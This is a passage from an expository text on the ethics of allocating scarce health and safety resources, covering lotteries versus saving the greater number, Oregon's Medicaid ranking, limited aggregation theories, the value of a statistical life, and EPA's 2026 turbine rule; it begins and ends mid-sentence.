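Expected deaths are the average number of deaths if the allocator faced the same choice many times. With a coin toss, five people die half the time and one dies the other half, so the average is (½ × 5) + (½ × 1) = 3. With either of the other lotteries, the average is (1/6 × 5) + (5/6 × 1) = 10/6, or about 1.67.

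Timmermann's lottery has the same odds as the proportional one but a different justification. Everyone has an equal chance of being drawn, and the five are more likely to be saved only because a rescuer who has come for one of them can save the rest. Walden objects that the same reasoning would support drawing the name of a person to abandon, which would give David a 5/6 chance of being saved and each of the five only 1/6, and raise expected deaths to about 4.3. Timmermann could answer that the rescuer has a reason to save each person but no reason to abandon anyone, so he should draw the name of someone to save. *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (2011) argues that opponents of consequentialism should prefer a coin toss if they must draw lots at all.

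Scanlon rejects the weighted lottery for a different reason. He argues, in a passage Doggett quotes, that once the rescuer has fully considered everyone's claim and found more reason to save the two, there is no reason "to reshuffle the moral deck". On this view, the fact that Christine is dying is a reason to save her, not to improve her odds in a draw.

### What the loser gets from a draw

A lottery gives David a chance to survive, which deciding by numbers does not. If he loses, the allocator can say that it was willing to save him and that he lost by chance. Spiekermann (2021) argues in *Good reasons for losers* that justifying the result to David requires both that he had an equal chance beforehand and that he could easily have won. Ordinary lotteries meet the second condition, but many lotteries that rely only on the allocator's ignorance do not.

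Walden argues that a rescuer doesn't need to toss a coin to choose which group to save, because chance has already decided who is in the larger group. If the rescuer knows only that five people are on one island and one is on the other, each person has, as far as he knows, a 5/6 chance of being among the five. He can therefore treat their positions as the result of a lottery and save the larger group. Walden adds that a coin toss and the way people end up on islands are both ordinary physical events, so neither is more truly random than the other.

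Spiekermann's condition helps to show when this argument is persuasive. A castaway could easily have landed on the other island. But if David needs the whole dose because of a disease he was born with, he could not easily have been one of the five who need less. A coin toss would give him a chance of being saved that he otherwise never had.

The cost of that chance depends on the size of the groups. Let *a* be the number of people in the larger group and *b* the number in the smaller. Compared with saving the larger group, the extra expected deaths are:

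*coin toss: (a − b) ÷ 2*

*proportional lottery: b(a − b) ÷ (a + b)*

With five people against one, the coin toss leads to an average of 2 more deaths than saving the larger group, and the proportional lottery leads to about 0.7 more. With one patient in A and two in B, the averages are 1/2 and 1/3. In Kerstein's choice between 50,000 people and five, a toss would lead to almost 25,000 extra deaths on average, while a proportional lottery would lead to about five. The average number of extra deaths under the proportional lottery is always less than the number of people in the smaller group, but it can still be high when both groups are large. With 1,000 people against 500, it is about 167.

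These figures show how much welfare fairness would have to be worth to justify a toss. In a tie, such as Diamond's case of Ann and Ben, a toss costs no lives, so even a slight reason of fairness is enough. With five against one, the fairness of a toss would have to be worth more than two lives. According to Walden, the philosopher John Broome accepts that fairness favours equal chances but thinks the good of saving more people often outweighs it. Parfit also sees some case for a toss between David and the five, but thinks it is outweighed. He adds that it is David's bad luck to be in the smaller group, and that a toss would only transfer this kind of bad luck to someone else.

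### Shared resources and actual policies

The drug owner in Taurek's case can choose freely because nobody else has a claim to his drug. A public fund is more like the ship in another of his examples. A volcano threatens many people at the north end of an island and a few at the south, and a Coast Guard captain has one ship for evacuating them. The ship belongs to all the islanders, so the captain may not favour his friends. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to sail north, because the islanders might have agreed in advance to a policy of saving the larger group.

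People would have good reason to agree to a policy of saving the larger group if nobody knew where they would be when the volcano erupted. Someone with an equal chance of being any one of six people in danger, five in one place and one in another, would have an 83% chance of survival if the captain saved the larger group. Her chance would be 72% with a lottery weighted by group size and 50% with a coin toss. This justifies the policy by its value to each person, and doesn't depend on five deaths being worse than one.

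But if some people live permanently in the south and already know they will be in the minority, they pay for a ship that will never be used to rescue them when others need it. Taurek thinks they could fairly demand an equal chance, lower payments or some other compensation. Parfit prefers that the majority pay the minority's share, since tossing a coin would lead to more deaths. Patients with a rare disease that is expensive to treat face a similar problem if a health service always saves the larger number. They know which group they belong to, and a tax refund would do little for someone who needs the treatment to live.

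The pandemic guidelines in earlier sections mostly relied on counting or ranking patients. The Italian doctors faced something close to Taurek's case, since one patient's long stay on a ventilator could mean that several others died. The Pittsburgh Framework uses a lottery, but only as a last resort to break ties. A draw at that stage gives each tied patient a chance without lowering the expected number of survivors, so even Parfit would approve of it.

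## Small benefits to many against a grave loss to one

Anyone who thinks two deaths are worse than one accepts that people's claims can combine. Programme C combines 10,000 claims, yet many people who would count lives would not choose C. Oregon ran into this problem in 1990, when it ranked medical treatments by the health gained per dollar.

### Oregon's priority list

Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes, to about 118,000 more people and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the public took an interest after a boy's family tried to raise $100,000 for a transplant that the state would not fund. In 1989 the legislature created a commission of eleven volunteers to rank treatments from most to least important. Legislators would then decide how far down the list the state could afford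 to go.

The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) ranked pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as uterine cancer and hysterectomy. Doctors estimated how patients would be doing five years after the onset of each condition, with and without treatment. A telephone survey asked 1,001 residents to imagine each of 23 symptoms and six sets of limits on daily life as permanent, and to rate it from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health).

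The survey adapted a Californian scale, which the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1992), in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, describes. On that scale, someone who spends most of the day in bed with a cough, and can look after herself but not do her job, scores 1 − 0.257 − 0.077 − 0.061 = 0.605. A year in that state counts as 0.605 of a "well-year", a unit much like the QALY. The commission then ranked treatments by the cost of each well-year, cheapest first:

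*cost per well-year = cost of the treatment ÷ (improvement in the score × years the improvement lasts)*

Suppose that capping a tooth costs $45 and raises a patient's score by 0.1 for five years, while an operation for appendicitis costs $5,000 and gives a patient 50 healthy years she would otherwise lose. The cap costs $90 per well-year and the operation $100, so the cap ranks higher. For the price of one operation, the state could cap 111 teeth, which would yield 55.5 well-years, compared with 50 from the operation. This is the same choice as the one between C and A, except that it includes costs.

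The real ranking had the same fault. DiPrete and Coffman recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that very cheap, effective treatments for minor conditions, such as crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking, ranked above more expensive and less reliable treatments for very serious ones. Under the first ranking, the state might have paid to cap teeth but not to remove an inflamed appendix. Every member of the commission, doctor or not, thought the result conflicted badly with their own judgement.

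Some of the odd placings probably came from poor data. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, compared the 1990 list with published estimates of cost-effectiveness and found a rank correlation of −0.08, which is almost no relation. The list was therefore a bad example of ranking by cost-effectiveness, but better data would not have stopped small benefits to many from outweighing a grave loss to one. The Californian scale takes off 0.17 for a group of complaints that includes crooked teeth and a runny nose, so sparing six people such a complaint for a year counts for slightly more than a year of one person's life.

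The commission dropped the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories, which it ranked mainly by what the public had said at meetings and hearings. Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and bring full recovery came first, and those that prevent death without full recovery came third. Treatments that speed recovery from an illness that would pass anyway came fourteenth. Within each category the commission ranked treatments by their expected benefit, then moved some items by hand. The Los Angeles Times reported a final list of 709 items, with treatment for bacterial pneumonia at the top.

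Federal lawyers later made the commission remove the survey results, in case they reflected prejudice against disabled people. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the estimated benefits had not had much influence on the order anyway, so the removal changed less than it might have. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), a newer method has been in use since 2008. It has nine categories. DiPrete and Coffman write that each category has a weight between 1 and 100, which the commission multiplies by ratings of the condition's impact, the treatment's effectiveness and the need for medical care. Cost only breaks ties, so a treatment can no longer move up the list just because the state could provide it 111 times for the price of one operation.

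Since the three programmes cost the same, the 1990 formula would rank them C, A, B. Under the 1991 categories, A would come first, B third and C probably fourteenth. DiPrete and Coffman conclude that the formula could show what it costs to remedy a condition but not how important it is to treat the condition at all. A defender of adding up benefits can answer that well-years are supposed to measure importance, so the state should have corrected the weights. Correcting them would change how many capped teeth outweigh a life, but some number still would, as is also true under the formulas that give priority to the worse off.

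### The transmitter room

Scanlon's best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), has the same structure but doesn't involve money. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Freeing him would require taking the station off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the station must free Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to an hour of that pain.

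Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, argues against protecting people by giving each death an infinite negative value. Such a rule would not help Jones, who is in agony but not dying. It also makes two deaths no worse than one, and implies that no number of people paralysed for life could outweigh a single death.

The year before Scanlon's book appeared, Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* that people already accept trades of this kind. A lower speed limit would save lives and add a few minutes to many journeys, yet hardly anyone thinks society must impose it. People drive for convenience knowing that traffic kills. If that is acceptable, Norcross reasons, many small benefits can outweigh some deaths, and it is hard to see why they should never outweigh this one.

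One reply is that drivers share the danger as well as the convenience, and nobody knows in advance who will die, whereas Jones is in pain now and the viewers risk nothing. The next section examines whether that difference matters enough. Norcross's example still shows that a critic of C cannot rely on the simple rule that no number of minor benefits ever justifies a policy under which more people die, because almost everyone who uses a road breaks that rule.

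### Counting only claims that are strong enough

Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, set out two judgements that many people share. One is that an allocator should save Ann's life rather than prevent any number of people from getting liver spots. The other is that if enough people would otherwise lose both legs, the allocator should help them instead of saving Bob's life. Limited aggregation is an attempt to get both cases right, since adding up every claim gives the wrong answer about Ann and always helping the person with the strongest claim gives the wrong answer about Bob.

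Alex Voorhoeve's version, from 2014, is the usual starting point. Two claims compete if the allocator cannot satisfy both. The rule then has two parts:

1. A claim is relevant when it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with, and otherwise it isn't.
2. The allocator should choose the option that satisfies the largest sum of relevant claims, with stronger claims counting for more.

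Voorhoeve decides whether a claim is strong enough by asking what a person may do for herself. Most people think someone may save herself from paralysis instead of saving a stranger's life, but may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. Claims against paralysis are therefore relevant to a claim against death, but claims against headaches are not. As Steuwer explains, the headache sufferer has no complaint when an outsider saves the stranger, because she would have had to do the same herself. The test depends on how far people may favour themselves, which is not fully settled. Many people spend money on small comforts when a charity could use it to save a life, and if they do nothing wrong, quite weak claims may be relevant.

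In the three programmes, each person in C stands to gain 0.005 QALYs, one eight-thousandth of what the patient in A would lose. On any ordinary view nobody may let a stranger die for the equivalent of less than two days of full health. C therefore drops out, and it would still drop out if it helped ten million people. The choice between A and B depends on how the fund measures the claims:

| Strength of a claim | A | B | C | Programme chosen |
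|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs lost without help | 40 | 18 + 18 = 36 | not relevant | A |
| Years of life lost | 40 | 30 + 30 = 60 | not relevant | B |
| Every death counts the same | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | not relevant | B |

A wins if the fund uses the disability weight of 0.6, and B wins if it doesn't. In the first row, each claim in B is only 45% as strong as the claim in A. If the fund required a claim to be at least half as strong as its strongest competitor, B's claims would be excluded too, and A would win even against a hundred such patients. Limited aggregation excludes C, but the fund must still decide how much a disabled person loses when she dies.

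### Circles and dropped options

Problems arise when there are more than two strengths of claim. Suppose patients face mild, moderate or severe impairments, with claims worth 1, 10 and 100 points respectively. Mild claims are relevant to moderate ones, and moderate claims to severe ones, but mild claims are not relevant to severe ones.

The preferences become circular with three groups: one severe claim (100 points), 11 moderate claims (110 points in total) and 111 mild claims (111 points in total). The moderate group takes priority over the severe claim, and the mild group takes priority over the moderate group, because their totals are higher. But the severe claim takes priority over the mild group, because mild claims don't count against a severe one.

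Norcross raised a related objection, which Liao and Lim restate. If all three groups need help at once, the severe claim makes the mild ones irrelevant, and the rescuer sets out to help the moderate group. A boulder then blocks the road to the severely affected person. Although the rescuer was not going to help her anyway, her claim no longer competes, so the mild claims become relevant again and he should turn round and help the mild group.

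Defenders of limited aggregation have mostly accepted these results. They argue that what an allocator can justify to people depends on who else needs help, so an option can matter even if nobody chooses it. This is reasonable for the severely affected person while she can still be saved, but it is harder to accept for the moderate group, who lose their rescue because someone else can no longer be reached.

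### Groups with mixed claims

Patrick Tomlin pointed out in 2017 that Voorhoeve's rule is also unclear when people in the same group have claims of different strengths. The allocator could compare each claim with the strongest claim on the other side, or with the strongest claim on either side. With the same points as before, both readings go wrong:

| Each claim must be relevant to | First choice | Change | Result |
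|---|---|---|---|
| the strongest claim on the other side | Group 1: one severe (100). Group 2: 11 moderate (110). Group 2 wins. | 20 mild claims join each group | Group 1 wins by 120 to 110 |
| the strongest claim on either side | Group 1: 111 mild (111). Group 2: 11 moderate (110). Group 1 wins. | One severe claim joins Group 1 | Group 2 wins by 110 to 100 |

In the first row, both groups grow by the same amount, but the verdict reverses. The new mild claims in Group 1 count because they compete only with moderate claims, while those in Group 2 don't count because they compete with a severe one. Tomlin objects that the rule gives equal claims unequal weight. In the second row, Group 1 loses because somebody with a grave need has joined it. Her arrival makes 111 mild claims in her group irrelevant, and her 100 points don't make up for the loss.

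The second result is especially bad for a view meant to protect people with strong claims. A hospital that followed this reading would have a reason to keep its sickest patient off the list of people who need its help.

Steuwer tries to repair the rule by appealing to its purpose. He thinks an allocator owes everyone it fails to save a justification that respects her, and that telling a dying person the staff were busy preventing headaches would trivialise her situation. His procedure starts with the strongest claims and balances claims against each other only if they are relevant to each other. Anyone with a strong claim can also veto all claims, on both sides, of a type that is irrelevant to hers, if counting them would lead to her not being saved.

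This gives better answers in both rows. In the first, the severe claim balances ten moderate ones, leaving one moderate claim in Group 2. Ten mild claims in Group 1 balance that one, and Group 2 then wins by 20 mild claims to 10. The severely affected person has no reason to use her veto, because she would also lose if the mild claims were excluded. In the second row, the mild claims are on her side, so she doesn't want to exclude them, and Group 1 still wins.

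Steuwer acknowledges a problem with the veto. Suppose Group 1 has one severe claim and 11 mild ones, and Group 2 has 11 moderate claims. Group 1 wins by 111 to 110. If each group gains one more severe claim, the new person in Group 2 can veto the mild claims, and Group 2 wins by 210 to 200. Adding the same claim to both groups has again reversed the verdict. Steuwer replies that the situation has changed, because Group 2 now includes someone to whom the allocator could not justify a decision settled by mild impairments. This fits the rest of his view, but anyone who found Tomlin's first case absurd may not find this one much better.

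### Horton's dilemma

In 2018 Joe Horton argued that every form of limited aggregation has one of two unacceptable results. Hart (2025), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates the problem with four losses: a lost finger (1 point), a lost limb (2), paraplegia (4) and death (8). A lost finger is relevant to a lost limb and to paraplegia but not to death, while a lost limb and paraplegia are relevant to all four.

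In the first half of the dilemma, Ward A has a dying man and Ward B has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. The hospital sends its staff to Ward A. Then 100 people facing paraplegia arrive in Ward A, and five people facing the loss of a limb arrive in Ward B. Ward A has gained more patients than Ward B, and their needs are graver. But some forms of limited aggregation, which match the strongest claims first, imply that the hospital should now switch to Ward B. The five limbs (10 points) outweigh the death (8), and once the death has been matched, the 1,000 fingers outweigh the 100 cases of paraplegia (400).

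Hart agrees with Horton that no acceptable theory can have this result. Steuwer's veto would prevent it here, because the dying man would be saved if the hospital ignored the fingers. But Hart thinks Steuwer's view still leads to a version of the same problem.

The other half concerns choices that the allocator combines. Hart's numbers give these results for four separate choices:

| Separate choice | Winner |
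|---|---|
| One death or five limbs | Limbs, 10 to 8 |
| 100 cases of paraplegia or 1,000 fingers | Fingers, 1,000 to 400 |
| One death or 1,000 fingers | Death, since fingers aren't relevant |
| 100 cases of paraplegia or five limbs | Paraplegia, 400 to 10 |

Suppose the hospital must choose between two wards, one with the dying man and the 100 people facing paraplegia, the other with the five limb patients and the 1,000 finger patients. Judging by the first two rows, it should choose the second ward, which contains both winners. But the last two rows pair the same patients differently, and there the first ward contains both winners. Whichever ward the hospital chooses, each group in it lost one comparison with a group in the other ward.

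Hart concludes that Horton's dilemma isn't really a dilemma. A careful theory can avoid the first result, and although no form of limited aggregation can avoid the second, he argues that it is harmless. Someone can pick the better player for every position and still lose to a team whose members play well together. Similarly, combining patients into one choice changes which claims compete, and on this view a claim's relevance depends on its competitors.

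He proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. In the combined case, the hospital would match the five limbs with paraplegia instead of with the death. This leaves nothing relevant to outweigh the dying man's claim, so the first ward takes priority. Hart thinks the untreated patients also get a better explanation, because it is easier to accept losing a limb so that the hospital could prevent paraplegia than so that it could prevent lost fingers.

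Horton had anticipated an answer of this kind with an example about buttons. On your left, one button saves the dying man and another saves the five limbs. On your right, one button prevents 100 cases of paraplegia and another saves 1,000 fingers. If your arms are too short to reach both sides at once, you face two choices, and should save the limbs and then the fingers. If your arms are slightly longer, you may save the dying man and the people facing paraplegia. Horton objects that nobody's life should depend on the length of your arms. Hart replies that what matters is whether pressing one button restricts which of the others you can press. If it doesn't, you should treat the two choices separately, however long your arms are.

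This answers the example, but some of the difficulty remains. When the buttons are independent, four combinations are possible, and Hart's approach leads to saving the limbs and the fingers. When someone wires the buttons together so that only two of those combinations remain, it leads to saving the dying man and preventing the paraplegia. Removing the two combinations that nobody wanted has reversed the choice between the two that remain, much as the boulder did in Norcross's case. In a health service, administrative arrangements link the choices. The dying man is saved if one committee has to fund whole wards, but not if two committees have separate budgets.

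### A fixed line

Liao and Lim blame these problems on comparing claims with each other. If a claim's relevance depends on its competitors, adding or removing a competitor can change whether the claim counts. They propose a fixed threshold instead. The allocator always counts and adds up the claims above it, and never counts a claim below it against one above it.

They draw the line with Liao's theory of what human beings need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as close relationships, learning and play. Death, paralysis and the loss of a limb or even a finger are above the line, because they affect the capacity to think, sense or move about. Liver spots, grazes and hangovers are below it. A mild headache may fall on either side, depending on whether it comes from a brain tumour or from eating ice cream too fast.

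With a fixed line, adding liver spots to both groups can't change a verdict, and there are no circles or reversals when an option disappears. Liao and Lim pay for this in three places:

- All claims above the line can outweigh each other in sufficient numbers. If a one-inch cut is just serious enough to count, then some number of one-inch cuts outweighs a death. In Hart's example, nine lost fingers would outweigh the dying man.
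- One claim just above the line defeats any number just below it, so the allocator should prevent a single one-inch cut instead of a million cuts of 0.9 inches. Liao and Lim answer that only the longer cut threatens someone's basic functioning, which makes it a different kind of harm, and that the line may in any case be blurred.
- In the version they prefer, nobody has a duty to satisfy claims below the line. An allocator may prevent five people's liver spots instead of ten people's, and someone who could cure liver spots by waving a wand would do nothing wrong by keeping it in her pocket.

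The last of these is a concession with a purpose. If treating ten liver spots must take priority over treating five, and saving a life is then added to each side, liver spots would decide which of two people lives, which Kamm considers disrespectful to the one who dies. Making liver spots irrelevant only when lives are at stake would bring back the kind of inconsistency that Liao and Lim want to avoid.

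Their line also makes the choice of programme C depend on the kind of ailment it treats, which its QALY total doesn't reflect. If the mild ailment is cosmetic, C is excluded. If it slightly impairs people's basic functioning for half a year, all 10,000 claims count and, measured in QALYs, C again wins by 50 to 40.

### What each view gives up

Defenders of the full sum have the most consistent position, because their preferences never form a cycle and their conclusions don't depend on whether one committee decides or two. But they must accept that the enjoyment of enough football fans could outweigh Jones's pain, and that 10,000 small comforts outweigh the life of the patient in A.

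Liao and Lim keep that consistency and can prevent the fans' claims from outweighing Jones's. But they give up a firm limit on adding up serious harms, so saving enough people from losing a finger can outweigh saving one person's life. Voorhoeve, Steuwer and Hart can avoid that result because they compare each claim with the claims that compete with it. However, they have to accept that combining two decisions into one may reverse the right choice in both.

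This last problem affects any agency that wants a single ranked list. Suppose the same money would help one severely impaired person, 11 moderately impaired people or 111 mildly impaired ones. If helping the one is preferred to helping the 11, the 11 to the 111, and the 111 to the one, no list can put them in the right order. Oregon needed a list, and its 17 categories worked more like fixed boundaries. Its commissioners weren't satisfied with those either, and moved some treatments across them by hand.

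## Small risks, statistical lives and the price put on them

Oregon's commissioners ranked treatments for people who were already ill, whereas a speed limit or a limit on factory smoke slightly changes the risk of death for millions of people, and nobody can tell in advance whose life it will save. To decide whether such a rule is worth its cost, governments often put a money value on small changes in that risk.

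### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying next year from polluted air, and each would pay $117 to remove it. Together they would pay $11.7 million. Removing the risk would prevent one death on average, so economists call $11.7 million the value of a statistical life. For any small risk,

*value of a statistical life = amount each person would pay ÷ reduction in each person's risk*

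According to Lubin, in *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used roughly this figure for decades, adjusting it for inflation. The actual number of deaths could differ from the average of one. If the 100,000 risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that nobody would have died, a 37% chance of one death and a 26% chance of two or more.

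The figure describes how people trade money against small risks. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* stresses that the figure is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Someone who would pay $117 to avoid a tiny risk of death might give everything she owns to avoid certain death, and that may be far less than $11.7 million. The figure also does not measure how much welfare her life contains or what she means to her family.

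EPA based its standard value on 26 studies. Most compared pay in safer and more dangerous jobs, and five were surveys of what people would pay for greater safety. EPA (2024) concedes in its guidelines for economic analysis that the data are old and may reflect outdated attitudes to risk and income. Rich people can pay more than poor people for the same safety, so relying strictly on willingness to pay would give their risks more weight. EPA avoids this by using one value regardless of age or income. That is a moral choice, much like the rule that every QALY counts the same, but unlike that rule, it counts preventing a death at 80 as much as preventing one at 20.

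If the fund counted $11.7 million for each death prevented, programme A would be worth $11.7 million and B $23.4 million, regardless of the patients' health or remaining years. C would beat B only if its 10,000 beneficiaries would each pay more than $2,340 for half a year's relief from a mild ailment. But the fund would be misusing the figure, which is meant for small risks, because the patients in A and B face certain death.

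### One million children

The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay before anyone knows who will die. Philosophers call this kind of judgement ex ante because it is based on each person's prospects before the outcome is known. An ex post judgement is based on how each person ends up. The difference matters to critics of aggregation who compare individual claims, because they have to decide whether a person's claim against a risky policy is a claim against a small risk or against death.

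In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of three vaccines. On a scale where 0 is death and 10 is a life in full health, life with one paralysed leg scores 8.

| Vaccine | What it does | Expected deaths | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-damaging | Saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs | 0 | 8 for every child |
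| Unreliable | Gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of full protection and otherwise fails | 1,000 | 9.99 for every child |
| Gene-dependent | Fully protects 999,000 children and fails for 1,000 whose genes, and names, doctors know | 1,000 | 10 for 999,000 children, 0 for 1,000 |

Frick favours the unreliable vaccine. He argues that if only one child, Ann, were in danger, a government that cared only about her interests would give her the unreliable vaccine, because 9.99 is better than 8. The same reasoning applies to each of the other children, so the government can tell each child, including those who later die, that it chose what was best for them given what anyone knew. If it chose the gene-dependent vaccine, it could not say this to the 1,000 children whom that vaccine is bound to fail.

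Adding up welfare would also favour the unreliable vaccine over the leg-damaging one, by 9.99 million to 8 million. But the unreliable and gene-dependent vaccines have equal totals, while Frick ranks the gene-dependent one last. His argument explains how someone can reject adding up welfare and still accept policies that will almost certainly kill somebody. Scanlon once judged risky policies ex post but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

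One reply to Norcross's point about speed limits is that drivers share both the danger and the convenience. Frick's argument also strengthens this reply. If faster roads improve every driver's prospects, each driver has reason to accept them for her own sake, and nobody needs to claim that many people's saved minutes outweigh one person's death. The reply is weaker for people who never drive but still face the danger when they cross the road.

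### What the losers can say

A child who dies after getting the unreliable vaccine has lost her life so that other children could keep the use of a leg. Her chance of survival was excellent, but that doesn't help her now. Someone who judges ex post compares her loss with the paralysed leg that each child would otherwise have had, and chooses the leg-damaging vaccine. It makes no difference that nobody could identify her in advance, because with a million children it is practically certain that some child will be in her position.

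Rüger objects to Frick's view with a variant of the case. Suppose doctors test all the children and find exactly 1,000 whom the gene-dependent vaccine will fail, but a computer fault destroys the list before anyone reads it. Each child's prospects are now 9.99 as far as anyone can tell, so Frick's view permits the vaccine, which it forbade while the list existed. Rüger cannot see why losing the list should make the deaths easier to justify, since the same children will die for the same reason.

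He also imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either kill Zeta, whose box has thin glass, or fire at the other 25, who will survive behind thicker glass but be disfigured, each scoring 9.5 on the scale. A critic of aggregation will save Zeta. But suppose the boxes are opaque, so that nobody knows who is in the thin one. Shooting at that box then gives each hostage an expected score of 250 ÷ 26, or 9.62, while firing at the others gives each 247.5 ÷ 26, or 9.52. Since the first option gives every hostage a better prospect, Frick's reasoning now implies that the person in the thin box should die.

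When everyone is equally likely to be in any position, the option with the best prospects is also the one with the largest total, as in Harsanyi's argument, where people choose without knowing which position they will occupy. Rüger concludes that Frick's view therefore lets aggregation back in. The view would also favour C among the three programmes if the 10,003 people did not yet know who would have which illness. Judging by prospects protects the patient in A only because somebody already knows that she is dying.

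Steuwer objects that the ex post view can make the same treatment acceptable for a small population and wrong for a large one, even though each person's risk is the same. The unreliable vaccine has a 0.1% chance of killing someone if the government gives it to one child, about a 63% chance if 1,000 children receive it, and a near 100% chance if a million do. He also compares two ways of averting a disaster in California, each of which would expose all 40 million residents to a 1 in 40 million risk of death. In one, a wheel is certain to pick a single victim. In the other, a gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing everyone and otherwise does no harm. Both lead to one expected death. If the ex post view discounts complaints by how unlikely the harm is, it implies a strong objection to the wheel and almost none to the gas, unless it adds up the residents' complaints.

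Steuwer's own solution depends on whether the victim is already determined. The child with the fatal gene exists and is certain to die, even if nobody can name her, so the government should treat her claim as a claim against death. When a truly random process will pick the victim, each person can so far complain only of a small risk. This resolves the case of the lost list. But it requires genuine chance in the world, and Rüger doubts that a moral theory should depend on that. If the unreliable vaccine fails because of undetected differences between children, its victims are already determined, just as they are with the gene-dependent vaccine.

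Whichever view is right about when imposing a risk is permissible, the people harmed may still have a claim to compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* holds that judging a practice by each person's prospects beforehand cannot explain why society should compensate the victims of useful but risky practices. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live with. That seems closer to how people think about a vaccine programme, which they may support while also wanting it to pay the families it harms.

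### Known patients and strangers

The dispute bears directly on the rule of rescue, which gives priority to identifiable people in imminent danger. Suppose a health service can either treat one dying patient or cut a million people's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 each, which would prevent ten deaths on average. Frick's approach compares the strongest individual claims, so the patient takes priority, because each of the others faces only a very small risk of death. Frick accepts this result and defends a principled priority for identified people.

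The ten people whom the service fails to protect will still die, and their families will know who they are. The term "statistical lives" describes what the service knows beforehand, not what these people lose. Naci and colleagues estimate how much health is lost by other patients, who are also statistical lives in this sense, when the NHS pays for expensive drugs. If losing the database makes no moral difference, it is hard to see why knowing someone's name should make one.

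A more defensible version of the rule would protect people who face a high risk, whether or not anyone can identify them. It would not favour a patient whose family has reached the newspapers over an equally ill patient whose family hasn't. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes the conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He finds that judging by prospects fits common intuitions in many such cases but perhaps not in all of them. Even this version of the rule would result in nine more deaths in the example, so its defenders need to say how large the difference in deaths must be before prevention should take priority.

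### Whether a price puts lives up for sale

EPA says that it does not value individual lives, although a figure of $11.7 million looks like the price of one, and anyone who accepts Kant's contrast between price and dignity will object to pricing a person. It compares the misunderstanding to a mugger's demand for "your money or your life", whereas its rules typically change people's yearly risk by at most 1 in 1,000. People already trade money for small reductions in risk when they buy a smoke detector or a safer car, and few would say that a driver who declines an optional airbag has sold her life.

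The reply answers the complaint about price tags, but not the whole objection. The driver chooses her own risk and keeps the money she saves, while someone who lives near a power station does neither. As EPA explains, a policy passes a benefit-cost test if those who gain *could* compensate those who lose, and the test doesn't require them to pay. A resident can accept that people trade money for safety and still object that an agency made the trade for her, at an average rate, and gave the money to someone else.

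An agency that refuses to name a price for a life still trades money against lives. If it orders a $5 million filter to prevent one expected death but rejects a $50 million filter that would do the same, it has implicitly valued preventing a death at somewhere between those amounts. If it avoids comparing such decisions, it may order the expensive filter in one city and reject ten cheap ones elsewhere, though the ten would have prevented nine more expected deaths for the same money. Kerstein's account faced this problem because it ranked a life above any amount of comfort without saying how much comfort a small risk to life is worth.

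Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* explains that the US Congress largely told EPA to set air pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of health, perhaps because people recoil from that calculation. Presidents since the early 1980s have required or encouraged agencies to make the comparison anyway, to inform officials and the public.

### When EPA stopped pricing cleaner air

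On 12 January 2026, EPA released a new rule on emissions from gas turbines, which are used in power stations and data centres. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone and fine particles, and the agency acknowledges that studies link these pollutants to lung disease and early death. In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), EPA said it was "no longer monetizing benefits" from reducing ozone or fine particles. It would still estimate emissions, but would not put a money value on these benefits again until it was confident enough in its models. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the change would apply to all proposals from the agency's air office.

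EPA's main reason was that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It argued that the effects of pollution become less certain as the air gets cleaner, and that it may need to treat pollution below the legal limits separately. It also criticised its own practice of assigning an average benefit to each ton of pollution reduced, since a ton does more harm near a city than in a desert.

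The criticism of averages is fair, especially for turbines that nobody has built yet, but uncertainty is normally a reason to give a range. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, told Hirji in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the agency had given ranges before. EPA took the same approach to the savings from its new rule. It did not know how many large, efficient turbines companies would build under a looser limit, so it assumed two to four every five years, guessed how much they would run, and counted 30 years of fuel savings for each.

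| Effect of the turbine rule, 2025–2032 | EPA's estimate | Money value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stricter limits | — | $19.4 million |
| Savings from the looser limit | — | $53.2 million to $106.4 million |
| Nitrogen oxides, total over the period | Between 765 tons less and 220 tons more | None |
| Early deaths and illness | None | None |

The money values use a 3% discount rate, and the tonnage is the sum of the agency's yearly figures. The rule tightened some limits and loosened one, so its effect on health, good or bad, may be small. The same treatment matters more when the agency applies it to major rules.

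Critics said that EPA had set the value of a life at zero. The agency's spokeswoman answered that "Dollars and cents don't define their worth", and its head, Lee Zeldin, said that it would still consider lives saved. That answer sounds like the Kantian objection to pricing. Whether the critics are right depends on how officials use the analysis, which has the form

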